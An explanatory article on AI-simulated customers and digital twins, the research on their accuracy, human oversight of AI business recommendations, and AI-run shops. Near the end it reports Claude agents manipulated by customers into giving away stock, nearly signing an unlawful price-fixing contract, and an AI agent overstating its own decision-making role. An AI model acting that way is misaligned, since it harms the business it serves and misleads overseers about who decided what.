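# Business decisions recommended by AI and supervised by humans: simulated customers, oversight and responsibility

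## What are simulated customers, and what does the human supervisor do?

A simulated customer is an AI model prompted or trained to answer questions as a customer would. In an afternoon, a company can ask thousands of them whether they would buy a product at a certain price and in certain packaging. Marketers also call them synthetic respondents, synthetic audiences or agentic twins. In *Generative AI as a tool for market research*, published by the MIT Sloan School of Management, John Horton, who teaches there, argues that market research has always tried to simulate the effects of decisions before anyone makes them, and that AI agents can now do some of the work that used to require people.

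The simulated customers' answers inform a business decision that needs a manager's approval. That manager is the supervisor, who has formal authority to approve, change or reject what the system recommends. The vendor is the firm that builds or sells the simulation.

### From customer data to a recommendation

A language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT, generates a simulated customer's answers. Its developers train it on a vast quantity of text. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable. After enough rounds of this, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. If it is given a description of a retired bus driver on a small pension, followed by a question about painkillers, it produces the kind of answer that tends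 to follow such a description. Nobody has put the question to the bus driver, who may not exist.

CVS Health, the American pharmacy and health care company, uses simulated customers on a large scale. Its *The Flight Simulator for Management* warns that language models used naively drift toward an "average internet persona" and reproduce stereotypes and majority opinions. People who build simulated customers therefore supply the models with data about the customers they want to imitate.

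If the data describe a group, the simulated customer is called a persona. It has an age, an income, a region and perhaps some habits, but it doesn't represent any particular person. McGill Delve's *Marketers are pushing the boundaries of machine psychology* describes the simplest version, in which a marketer asks a chatbot how a white, middle-aged woman accountant from rural Ohio might respond to an advertisement. A company can use one persona to represent a whole segment, or create many personas that vary as real customers do. Urdiales Antelo (2025), in *This AI Simulation Marketing Technology Will Transform the Market in 2026*, calls the first approach top-down and the second bottom-up.

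A digital twin imitates one real person and takes far more data than a persona does. Toubia, Gui and colleagues published *Twin-2K-500*, a data set for building twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. Simile, the vendor that works with CVS Health, began with two-hour interviews in which an AI interviewer asked about 1,000 Americans about their life histories and values. Simile gave each twin the transcript of its person's interview, and the software retrieves the relevant parts when the twin gets a question. Researchers can test a twin directly by asking it and the real person the same question. A persona doesn't represent a specific person, so researchers can only compare totals for the group.

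The questions are much like those in an ordinary survey. CVS Health used a technique called MaxDiff, in which respondents choose the most and least important items from a short list, so they cannot rate everything as important. Researchers can then ask the same simulated customers to explain their choices.

The software then adds up the answers. If simulated customer *i* stands for *w<sub>i</sub>* real customers and would buy with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the forecast number of buyers is the sum of *w<sub>i</sub>* × *p<sub>i</sub>* over the whole panel. Before relying on this forecast, a careful company runs a back-test. It simulates a past study or a past season's sales without giving the simulation the known result, then compares the two.

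*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The step from prediction to recommendation is easy to overlook. If a system predicts that three per cent of buyers will leave after a change, a recommendation to make the change follows only once somebody has told the system what the company wants and how much it minds losing those buyers.

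### The pharmacy case

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain sells an own-brand painkiller for $2 a packet, the cheapest it stocks, and earns 40 cents on each. It is considering replacing it with a $4 painkiller that would earn $1.20 a packet. The chain asks 10,000 simulated customers, each representing one current buyer, what they would do. The system forecasts that the chain would lose 3% of its buyers. For every 100 packets it sells now, it earns $40; after the switch, it would sell 97 and earn $116.40. The system recommends the switch. The category manager, who runs the chain's range of pain relief, has one afternoon to decide.

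The forecast is right on average and badly wrong for poor customers. Say that 2,000 of the 10,000 buyers are poor.

| | Buyers now | Forecast to stop buying | Actually stop buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor customers | 2,000 | 60 (3%) | 220 (11%) |
| Other customers | 8,000 | 240 (3%) | 80 (1%) |
| All | 10,000 | 300 (3%) | 300 (3%) |

The chain's total sales after the switch will match the forecast exactly, so they won't reveal the error. Asking the system for a breakdown by income wouldn't have helped the manager catch it either, because the breakdown would have shown the same 3% for both groups. The poor customers' simulated answers were wrong before any averaging. To discover this, she would need information from outside the simulation, such as sales records from poorer districts after an earlier price rise, or a phone call to a pharmacist who works in one.

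### Three places for a supervisor

Designers of automated systems describe human supervision by where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of data, decision and action, though usage varies a little. A person *in the loop* must approve each decision before the system acts on it. A person *on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself and intervenes when something looks wrong. A person *over the loop* sets the goals and limits beforehand and reviews the results afterwards, without following individual decisions.

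The category manager is in the loop. She would be on the loop if the chain let software change thousands of prices every night while she monitored alerts. A director above her, who told the system to look for higher margins and will read the quarterly figures, is over the loop. His instruction shaped the painkiller recommendation before she saw it. A company can have people in all three roles at once.

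A company delegates when it lets the system settle a decision, and it may do so openly. The consultancy BCG advises its clients to sort decisions by risk. It would use a panel of personas as the main source of research for product names and basic claims, but for high-risk matters it would give tests with people more weight than the panel. Sorting takes some judgement, because BCG recommends such panels for predicting the effect of price changes but also lists "forecasting" among the high-risk uses. The painkiller decision could therefore fall into either category.

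People can also delegate a decision to the system without saying so. Suppose the manager opens the file and sees a forecast of a small loss of buyers and a tripled margin. She has no sales figures by income, and she knows that the director wants the money. Three hours later, she signs. If she would also have signed a false forecast, the system made the decision, although an auditor would find her name on the approval.

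One cause of this is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. She had the formal right to override the system's recommendation. But supervision counts as meaningful oversight when the supervisor has the knowledge, time, power and motive to change the outcome, and that afternoon she lacked at least the knowledge and the time.

Keeping "humans in the loop" can also mean having researchers oversee how simulated customers are used. In IT Brew's *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology* (2026), Sri Narasimhan, who heads customer insights at CVS Health, uses the phrase for the work of his research team, which controls how employees prompt the twins and looks into odd results. He tells staff to investigate unexpected answers rather than discount them. This is sensible advice for researchers, but it directs their attention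 to surprises, so they may not check an ordinary-looking forecast, such as one that 3% of buyers will leave. CVS Health also reports a confidence score from 0 to 100% with its simulated results and adjusts the threshold to suit the organisation's appetite for risk. If a company approved every result above the threshold without review, whoever set the threshold would in effect be making the decision.

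If some of those 220 poor customers go without pain relief, people will want to know who is responsible, which can mean several things. A person is answerable if they can properly be asked to give reasons for the decision, and blameworthy if they deserve moral criticism for it or its results. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and a company can be liable even if nobody in it deserves blame. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible, for example because the manager trusted the system, the vendor only supplied a forecast, and the director never heard of the painkiller.

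### Who uses them, and how the vendors argue

CVS Health has published a good deal about its own programme. In 2025 it asked its twins why patients fail to take their medicines. In their answers, the strongest influences were trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handles medicines correctly, followed by convenience. Simulated patients who had stopped their treatment gave reasons such as confusing instructions and anxiety about the timing of refills. Press reports disagree on the number of twins. The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026) gives 400,000, while IT Brew reported over 100,000 in March 2026. CVS Health's own paper reports 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 *participants*.

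Simile is the best funded of the vendors described here. It raised $100 million in February 2026, and on 30 July it announced another $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. Deloitte and the financial app Wealthfront are also clients. CVS Health's venture capital arm has invested in Simile, so CVS has a financial interest in the product when it comments on it.

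Its rival Aaru mostly uses personas in the sense meant here, thousands of agents that each have an age, an income and a postcode, though it also draws on records such as card purchases. In *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*, Roytburg (2026) names EY, Accenture, McDonald's and Bayer among Aaru's clients and investors. Aaru raised money in December 2025 at a headline valuation of $1 billion, when its annual recurring revenue was still under $10 million. New firms keep entering the market, including Vectorial, a San Francisco company described in Mint's *Vectorial raises $3 million in funding to expand its AI model*.

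Banks have also tried simulated customers. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a trial with about 330,000 customers. Offers that the bank personalised with the help of twins drew more responses than its usual messages, although the comparison does not isolate what the AI contributed. Smaller clients are warier. In Digiday's *Why agencies are taking a hybrid approach to synthetic audience research*, an analyst at the advertising agency Crowley Webb says the agency has even used personas to set a price, but its clients all choose a mixture of simulated and real respondents. She says she would struggle to sell them purely simulated research.

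Vendors argue that simulated customers make research faster. Narasimhan, speaking as a satisfied customer, says that a study which took four to six weeks now takes 15 to 30 minutes. Vectorial claims that its clients can do up to 40 times more research than before, often for less money. Another selling point is that a company can question simulated patients with rare or embarrassing conditions as often as it likes. Vendors also compare their product with how managers decide now, which Simile's *The Simulation Company* describes as trusting "intuition, experience, and luck". That comparison is fair for many decisions, but less persuasive when the company could run a cheap trial in ten shops instead.

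Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh told Roytburg that "people lie" in surveys. In an EY survey, 82% of respondents said that they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died, but Koh says that only 20 to 30% actually do. Aaru ran the same survey with simulated respondents, without seeing the result, and about 40% of them said yes. On Koh's figures, the simulation was much closer to the truth than the survey, but still too high by at least ten percentage points. False answers are also a problem for twins built from interviews, which learn from what people say about themselves. A twin that copies a person's answers perfectly will copy the false ones too. Koh makes this complaint about his competitors and says that Aaru avoids the problem by training on behaviour, but he has not disclosed how its system works.

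The accuracy claims also come from the sellers. Simile's head of product gives a range of 85 to 99%, depending on the question and the population, and Narasimhan gives 85 to 95%. These percentages don't all measure the same thing. In CVS Health's paper, 85% is how well Simile's agents predicted people's survey answers, relative to how consistently those people repeated their own answers. A second figure, "up to 95%", is the agreement between the company's simulations and findings it already had. CVS Health also calibrates its agents on old survey responses and test results, and the paper does not say whether it kept those findings out of the calibration, as a proper back-test would require. The paper advises companies to report accuracy for each segment, which is the figure the category manager needed, but it does not report any segment figures itself.

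## How closely do simulated customers match real ones?

A simulation can be accurate about one person's survey answers, the average of a group, or what people buy, without necessarily being accurate about the others. If the errors of individual twins cancel out, the group average is right even though many of the twins are wrong. Accurate survey answers can still mislead a shop if people don't buy what they say they would. The pharmacy chain needs to know about purchases, but most published evidence concerns survey answers and averages.

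### Ranking new products

The most encouraging result for companies comes from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 57 surveys, each about one proposed product, in which a large personal care company had asked 9,300 Americans in total how likely they were to buy it, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each respondent's age, income and other demographic details, showed them the same product description and asked them the same question. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced them several times. Seven of the nine authors work for PyMC Labs, a data consultancy, and two for Colgate-Palmolive, so both employers stand to gain if the method works.

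When the researchers asked for a number, the models nearly always produced a 3, while most real people had chosen 4 or 5. So they asked for a short written reaction instead and converted it into a rating. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares the reaction with five reference statements, one for each rating, which run from an unlikely purchase to a likely one. If *s<sub>r</sub>* is the similarity to the statement for rating *r*, and *s<sub>min</sub>* is the lowest of the five similarities, the probability of rating *r* is

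*p<sub>r</sub>* = (*s<sub>r</sub>* − *s<sub>min</sub>*) / Σ<sub>k</sub> (*s<sub>k</sub>* − *s<sub>min</sub>*).

Suppose a reaction has similarities of 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.48 and 0.42 to the statements for ratings 1 to 5. Subtracting the lowest leaves 0, 0.04, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.12. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0, 9, 23, 41 and 27%, for an average rating of about 3.9. The researchers repeated this with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results. The similarity between the distributions of GPT-4o's ratings and human ratings then rose from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 means they are identical.

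Their headline figure of 90% compares how GPT-4o and people ranked the products. Across the 57 products, GPT-4o's average ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with the human averages. To judge this result, the researchers estimated how well one group of people would predict another. They split each survey's respondents at random into two halves, correlated the halves' average ratings across the products, and repeated this 2,000 times. People rated nearly all the products at about 4, so chance had a large effect on the ranking, and the halves correlated at only about 0.80. GPT-4o's 0.72 is 90% of this "attainable" correlation.

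A second human panel is a sensible benchmark, but a simulation could do better. A simulation that predicted each product's true average, with no sampling noise, would correlate with a human panel at the square root of 0.80, or about 0.9. The correlation of 0.72 is about 80% of that.

Both percentages compare the simulation with what people said they intended to buy, and nobody in the surveys bought anything. The correlation would also have been the same if the simulation had rated every product half a point too low. A company can use such a result to choose which of 57 ideas to develop further, but not to predict how many customers will leave after a price rise.

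A manager who checks only whether simulated answers look natural may choose the less useful simulation. In one test, the researchers removed all demographic details from Gemini's instructions, and the distribution of its ratings became more like the human one, with similarity rising from about 0.8 to 0.91. But the correlation fell to 50% of the attainable level with the best set of reference statements, compared with 92% when the model had the details. Averaged over all six sets, it was only 15.5%. Gemini now rated almost everything highly, as real respondents do, but its ratings were much worse at separating the better products from the worse ones. Some of this loss may come from the method used to convert written reactions into ratings, because the correlation was 64% of the attainable level when Gemini converted the same reactions itself.

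The method beat a conventional statistical model. Maier and colleagues trained the model on half of the surveys and tested it on the other half. It reached 65% of the attainable correlation, compared with 88% for GPT-4o, which had seen none of the survey results. However, they had adjusted the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, so the 90% figure may overstate the method's accuracy, and they acknowledge they don't know how well it would work on other surveys. They suspect it works for oral care because people discuss toothpaste so much online. The simulated customers matched the human pattern fairly well for age and income, including lower interest among people short of money, but less well for gender and region.

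### Copying a particular person

In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) at Columbia University set a harder test, in which each twin had to match the person it imitated. They took twins from Twin-2K-500, a public data set built on more than 500 questions per person, and invited the people they imitated back for 19 new studies. The 1,784 participants and their twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions about subjects such as luxury goods, privacy, news and hiring by algorithm. The researchers registered the studies and their 164 outcomes in advance, so they couldn't select outcomes afterwards to suit a conclusion.

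They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. In the journal version, the twins averaged 0.748, while random answers scored 0.629. GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts, which is statistically indistinguishable from the twins' result. The hundreds of other answers in each twin's profile had added almost nothing to its accuracy.

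People don't repeat their own answers perfectly either. The study's preprint, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), compares the twins with people who answered the same questions twice and scored 0.817. The comparison is rough because that score comes from different tasks with the same panel, and the journal version omits it. If we accept the comparison, the twins' score was 63% of the way from random answers to human consistency, and the score of the model given no information about individuals was 56% of the way.

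The detailed profiles helped more with telling people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.197 for the twins, 0.145 for demographic personas and 0.080 for the model without any personal information. A correlation of about 0.20 is weak, but correlation can improve even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4, and their demographic personas both answer 3. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are also off by one point each, but they put the two people in the right order. This gives a company some help in deciding which customers to contact first, but hardly any in finding out how strongly they feel.

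The twins' results look better when compared with those of a conventional prediction model, which the researchers trained on real answers to each new question. The model needed answers from about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation, and even with 650 participants its correlation stayed below 0.29. So people may be hard to predict from this sort of information, whatever the method.

### Five distortions

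After seeing these results, Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors and described five. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the registered tests.

The first, which they call *insufficient individuation*, is that the twins resemble one another too much. The twins' answers varied less than the human answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were also closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people the twins imitated. This is a problem for a shop that wants to know who will stop buying, because those customers may be the unusual ones.

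The twins also *stereotyped*. Their answers were closer to those of a demographic persona than to those of the person each twin represented. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release about the study, gives the example of a twin that answers like an average woman instead of the individual woman it represents. A company may pay for detailed customer data and still get answers close to those of a persona.

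*Representation bias* means that accuracy differs between groups. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. In the pharmacy case, the forecast was wrong for poor customers, so a manager who had read this study would have had a specific reason to distrust the forecast.

The twins also had *ideological biases*. They expressed more trust in other people and more support for government regulation of fees and surcharges than their human counterparts did. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive. A company that used them to test a new way of tracking its customers would probably underestimate those customers' objections.

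Finally, the twins were *hyper-rational*. They showed perfect knowledge where real people were ignorant, and they failed to reproduce some well-known shopper quirks. One is the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it is in the middle of the range. If the chain put a $9 painkiller next to the $4 one, some real customers might choose the $4 packet because it now looked moderate. Shops plan their ranges around such effects, but a twin that compares only price and ingredients would not reproduce this one.

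Simulated customers can seem more accurate when they are tested on published experiments. The twins showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected) in a classic test, but none in a new, unpublished test. Peng and colleagues think the classic result was probably in the model's training text, a problem researchers call leakage. A simulation can therefore pass a test by reproducing a known finding without being able to predict a new one.

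### Richer data and a newer model

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), a group mostly from Stanford, got considerably better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They used the two-hour AI interviews with 1,052 Americans described earlier and surveys of the same people. They revised the paper in 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released that September. Three of the authors co-founded Simile, a fourth holds shares in it, and a fifth co-founded another simulation firm. The group collected the data before either company existed and revised the paper afterwards.

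The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The researchers removed the target questions from the twins' profiles and counted how often each twin chose exactly the same answer as the person it simulated. The two studies score accuracy differently, so the figures below can be compared within a column but not across columns.

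| Information about the person | Peng and colleagues: closeness of answers | Park and colleagues: identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 35% |
| None | 0.734 (model with a blank profile) | 59.3% (everyone gets the most common answer) |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 60.4% |
| Full profile | 0.748 | 72.8% (interview and survey) |
| Same people asked again | 0.817 (different tasks, from the preprint) | 79.5% |

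Here the personal data made a clear difference. They also roughly halved seven common distortions. For example, the spread of the twins' answers rose from 70% of the human spread with demographics alone to 87% with the full profile. The accuracy gap between education groups shrank from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points, and the gap between income groups from 3.7 to 2.6. The remaining gaps were no larger than the gaps in how consistently the people themselves answered, which suggests that twins are not necessarily worse for poorer customers. But only 2.3% of the sample had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, so the study provides little evidence about the least educated.

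The table also helps interpret the vendors' percentages. Simile's figure of 85% is a twin's accuracy divided by people's own consistency. On the revised numbers, the full profile scores 72.8 / 79.5, or 92%. Giving everyone the most common answer scores 59.3 / 79.5, or 75%, so a score of 85% on this scale is less impressive than it sounds.

The personal data may have helped much more at Stanford than at Columbia partly because Stanford used a newer model. Columbia also tried GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek without much improvement, but none of those was as recent as Opus 5.5. The questions probably matter too. The General Social Survey asks about work, religion, family and politics, and the interviews had covered many of the same topics. Park and colleagues estimate that an interview contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. The Columbia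 studies asked about less familiar things. If this is right, a twin with ten years of pharmacy purchases in its profile could be useful for questions about painkillers, while one built from a life story might be little better than a persona. Park and colleagues similarly say that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth its cost for questions about fitness.

### How many real people is a simulated panel worth?

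Many business decisions need only an average, so unreliable individual twins may not matter. In the Columbia study, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Both versions of the paper compare this difference with asking ten people.

The average answer from *n* randomly chosen people differs from the true average by chance, with an expected squared error of *σ*²/*n*, where *σ* is the standard deviation. The twins' squared error is about (0.352*σ*)², or 0.124*σ*². Setting the two equal gives *n* = 1 / 0.124, or about eight people. Peng and colleagues round the twins' squared error to 0.12*σ*² and call it approximately equal to the 0.1*σ*² expected from ten people. Even eight is slightly too high, because the square of the average error is smaller than the average of the squared errors whenever the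 twins' accuracy varies between questions.

The chain can't fix this by simulating more customers. When a company surveys more people, their individual oddities cancel out, but the twins share the same model and many of its errors. If the chain's 10,000 simulated customers were as accurate as Columbia's twins, they would be about as informative on a typical question as eight real customers picked at random. The same calculation for Park and colleagues, whose best twins missed the average by 0.16 standard deviations, gives about 39 people. That is a real improvement, but it comes from one famous survey whose published results may have been in the model's training data.

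Twins might still save money if a company combined them with a smaller human survey. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) at the University at Buffalo tested a way to do this. Researchers put the same question to some real people and to their twins, measure how far off the twins are, and use that to correct the answers of other twins whose human counterparts weren't asked. The correction removes the average error, but the extra twins make the estimate more precise only if their answers predict which people will answer above or below their group's average.

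Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, using GPT-4.1-mini to simulate a "twin" of each participant. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people's answers, the average effect was fairly similar for people (0.76 standard deviations) and twins (0.94). But after controlling for the wording each had seen, the correlation between individual people's answers and those of their twins was only 0.003. In four of the 12 experiments, the effect for twins was in the opposite direction to the effect for people.

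They then considered a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned participants and asked whether twins could make up the rest. Even an unlimited number of twins can remove at most a share of the uncertainty equal to the square of the correlation. Replacing a tenth of the participants therefore requires a correlation above √0.1, or about 0.316. The highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.260 and the median was 0.028, so twins could not make up for the missing participants.

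A second test, on how Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other, included newer models such as GPT-5.4. Newer models came closer to the human averages, but even under favourable assumptions they removed at most 6.9% of the uncertainty. More detailed personas helped some models and hurt others. Real answers helped much more. With demographic profiles, GPT-4.1-mini missed the human results by 46.6 points, when those results were themselves between 24 and 38 points. A correction based on 25 real respondents reduced the error to 15.0 points, and 500 respondents reduced it to 3.5. A company that wants a trustworthy average from a simulation should therefore expect to pay for some real interviews.

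### From answers to purchases

None of these studies compares a simulation with actual sales. Maier and colleagues note that their simulated consumers can't fully capture the circumstances of real purchases, such as tight budgets and exposure to marketing. A sales forecast built on simulated survey answers can be wrong because the simulated answers may differ from what customers would say, and because customers may not do what they say.

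The closest evidence to spending comes from economic games in which Park and colleagues let people win real money. In one, a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys, which had helped so much in predicting attitudes, didn't help here. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with full profiles missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. When the same people played again two weeks later, their choices differed by 0.21. The twins' choices were too close to the one that earns the most money. Sharing money with a stranger isn't shopping, but the result is a reason not to assume that a twin that predicts a customer's opinions will also predict her spending.

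In the same study, the full-profile twins exaggerated the effects in five psychological experiments by a median factor of 4.9, although the order of the effects by size was almost the same as in people. If the same happened with pricing, a simulation could correctly identify the more damaging of two price rises but greatly overestimate the damage.

The story from Aaru's co-founder about heirs who say they will keep their parents' wealth manager, and then leave, is attractive because it is about behaviour. But it is a vendor's anecdote about one question, and outsiders cannot tell how many other questions Aaru tried. The answer may also have been in the model's training text. Still, a simulation that matched the survey's 82% exactly would have been wrong about behaviour by more than 50 percentage points, so buyers should ask a vendor who claims 95% accuracy whether that figure is measured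 against survey answers or behaviour.

### Back-testing a forecast

A company can run a better test than most of these researchers, because it has sales records. The pharmacy chain could back-test the simulation on an earlier price rise for its cough syrup. It would have to keep the known result from influencing the simulation, and withholding the sales records may not be enough. The outcome may have appeared in the press and so in the model's training text, or an analyst may have adjusted the prompts until they reproduced it. The safest tests use recent events or unpublished trials.

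The chain should also run a simple forecast, such as one that assumes each price rise will lose the same share of buyers as the last. If the simulation can't beat that forecast, its accuracy score matters little. The manager also can't rely on her instinct for when twins will be wrong. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for people and for twins. The range of the experts' estimates contained the true human effect in all five experiments but missed the twins' effect in three.

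To catch an error like the one in the painkiller forecast, the chain would have to back-test poorer and richer districts separately, over enough products to rule out luck.

How accurate the forecast must be depends on the decision. If the manager cares only about profit, the painkiller forecast could have been very inaccurate, because at $1.20 a packet the chain needs only 34 sales to earn what it now earns from 100. But if the manager also wants to know how many poor customers would stop buying, an error of eight percentage points is the difference between 60 people and 220.

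## Can strategic decisions be delegated in the same way as market tests?

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to know which of ten packages for its cough sweets will sell best, and it runs about twenty such tests a year. It can ask simulated customers to choose, then sell all ten in a few shops and learn within weeks whether the simulated choice was the best seller. Random guesses would be right in about two of the twenty tests, so if the simulation is right in twelve, the chain has good grounds for delegating the next choice to it.

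Now suppose the chain is deciding whether to open shops in a neighbouring country, or to stop selling cheap own-brand medicines. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, define strategic decisions as choices among long-term courses of action that can determine how a firm performs. They say these decisions are hard because the stakes are high, the situation is new and complex, and feedback is late and noisy.

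### Why a good record on surveys may not carry over

Strategic decisions are rare, so a company can't build a record of how well the simulation handles them. If the chain has entered two foreign markets in ten years and the simulation recommends both entries in a back-test, the chain has learned very little. If half of such ventures succeed, a program that always recommended going ahead would have a one in four chance of being right both times.

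Many strategic decisions also lack a precedent in the data. The model's training text and the chain's sales records cover thousands of small changes in price and packaging, but perhaps no case of a pharmacy dropping all its cheap medicines at once. The chain could correct the simulation with real answers about past price rises. But as Wang and colleagues point out, applying such a correction to a different population requires the further assumptions that the two populations overlap and that the errors stay the same. The same problem arises when the chain moves from familiar decisions to a new kind.

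Competitors may respond to a strategic decision, but they seldom care about a new package. The painkiller forecast assumed that other shops would do nothing, in which case 97 of every 100 buyers stay and the chain earns $116.40 from them. If a supermarket across the road launched its own $2 painkiller and took half of those 97, the chain would earn about $58. That is still more than the $40 it earns now, but customers who leave may take their prescriptions with them. If each of the 51 or 52 lost customers had also brought in $2 of profit on other products, the chain would lose a further $103, making the switch a mistake.

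Csaszar and colleagues suggest that companies could simulate competitors too. This is harder than simulating customers, because some errors about thousands of separate customers cancel out, while one wrong guess about what the supermarket's board will do can ruin the whole forecast.

Slow feedback stops the chain from improving the simulation. Three years after entering a country, the chain may be losing money because customers dislike the shops, because of a recession, or because it hired a poor manager. It will also never see what would have happened if it had not entered the country.

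Errors are more expensive when a decision is hard to reverse, even if the forecast is just as accurate. The chain can replace an unpopular package next month, so it can tolerate a simulation that is wrong in eight tests out of twenty. A ten-year lease is harder to cancel. The painkiller decision is in between, because the chain could restock the $2 packet within weeks, but some customers might not return.

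### How well do models write and judge business plans?

Csaszar and colleagues tested a language model on both tasks. For the first, they randomly selected ten business plans from applications to a European start-up accelerator, which gives young companies money and advice. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem, and it wrote the rest: the solution, the market and the way to reach customers. They also had a model correct the spelling and grammar of the entrepreneurs' own plans, so that writing errors wouldn't decide the result. Then 250 people with investment experience each rated ten plans without knowing who or what had written them.

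On average, the raters scored the AI's plans 0.14 standard deviations higher than the entrepreneurs'. They recommended accepting 57% of the entrepreneurs' plans and about 62% of the AI's. But the AI's advantage came entirely from the plans that the accelerator had rejected, since its versions of the accepted plans scored about the same as the entrepreneurs'. The entrepreneurs had also chosen the problems, which is arguably a large part of strategy.

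The second study used 138 plans from a start-up competition, each scored by three to five venture capitalists or other investors. GPT-3.5 scored the same plans by the same criteria, and its scores correlated at 0.52 with the judges' average. The correlation held for plans submitted after the model's training data ended, so the model wasn't just reproducing information about these companies from its training data.

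A correlation of 0.52 is better than it sounds, because the judges barely agreed with one another. The agreement between individual judges was only 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A standard formula gives the correlation to expect between the average scores of two separate panels of *k* judges whose individual agreement is *r*:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With four judges and *r* = 0.25, this is 1 / 1.75, or about 0.57. So GPT-3.5 agreed with the panel almost as well as a second panel would have. By the same reasoning, a single extra judge would have correlated with the panel at only about 0.38.

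These results concern opinions about plans, and neither study followed the companies to see which ones succeeded. If investors overrate a fashionable idea, a model that also overrates it will closely match their scores. The association between the model's scores and the judges' views was also weakest on the questions that matter most to strategy. It was 0.21 for innovation and 0.24 for whether the product met a real customer need, compared with 0.57 for a plan's financials. GPT-3.5 was already dated when the paper appeared, and current models may do better, but there would still be no business results to compare their scores with.

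### What happened when a model ran a shop?

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment with real sales, in which the company had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers' messages. People from Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems, filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

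Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it announced it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

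Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports better results than the first phase. The company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, let the model see what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most useful changes. It did not give the model access to the payment system, so a person still handled every purchase.

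Adding an AI chief executive helped much less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids it. A company that has one copy of a model supervise another should expect both to miss some of the same things.

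The customers often tried to trick the system, which made the test harsher than ordinary trade. Anthropic invited Wall Street Journal reporters to try it, and they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Most of Claudius's decisions were much more like testing a package than entering a market. It set hundreds of small prices, could change them the next day, and soon saw whether people bought. These are good conditions for improvement, and the shop did improve.

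Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. In spring 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) lists hiring, choosing stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers among Luna's tasks.

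Luna claimed in an interview with Sherwood News that it makes the strategic decisions. But people had already decided to open a shop in San Francisco and set its budget. The company also made the decision that is hardest to reverse, which was to take on the lease. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, so the lease comes to $270,000 over three years.

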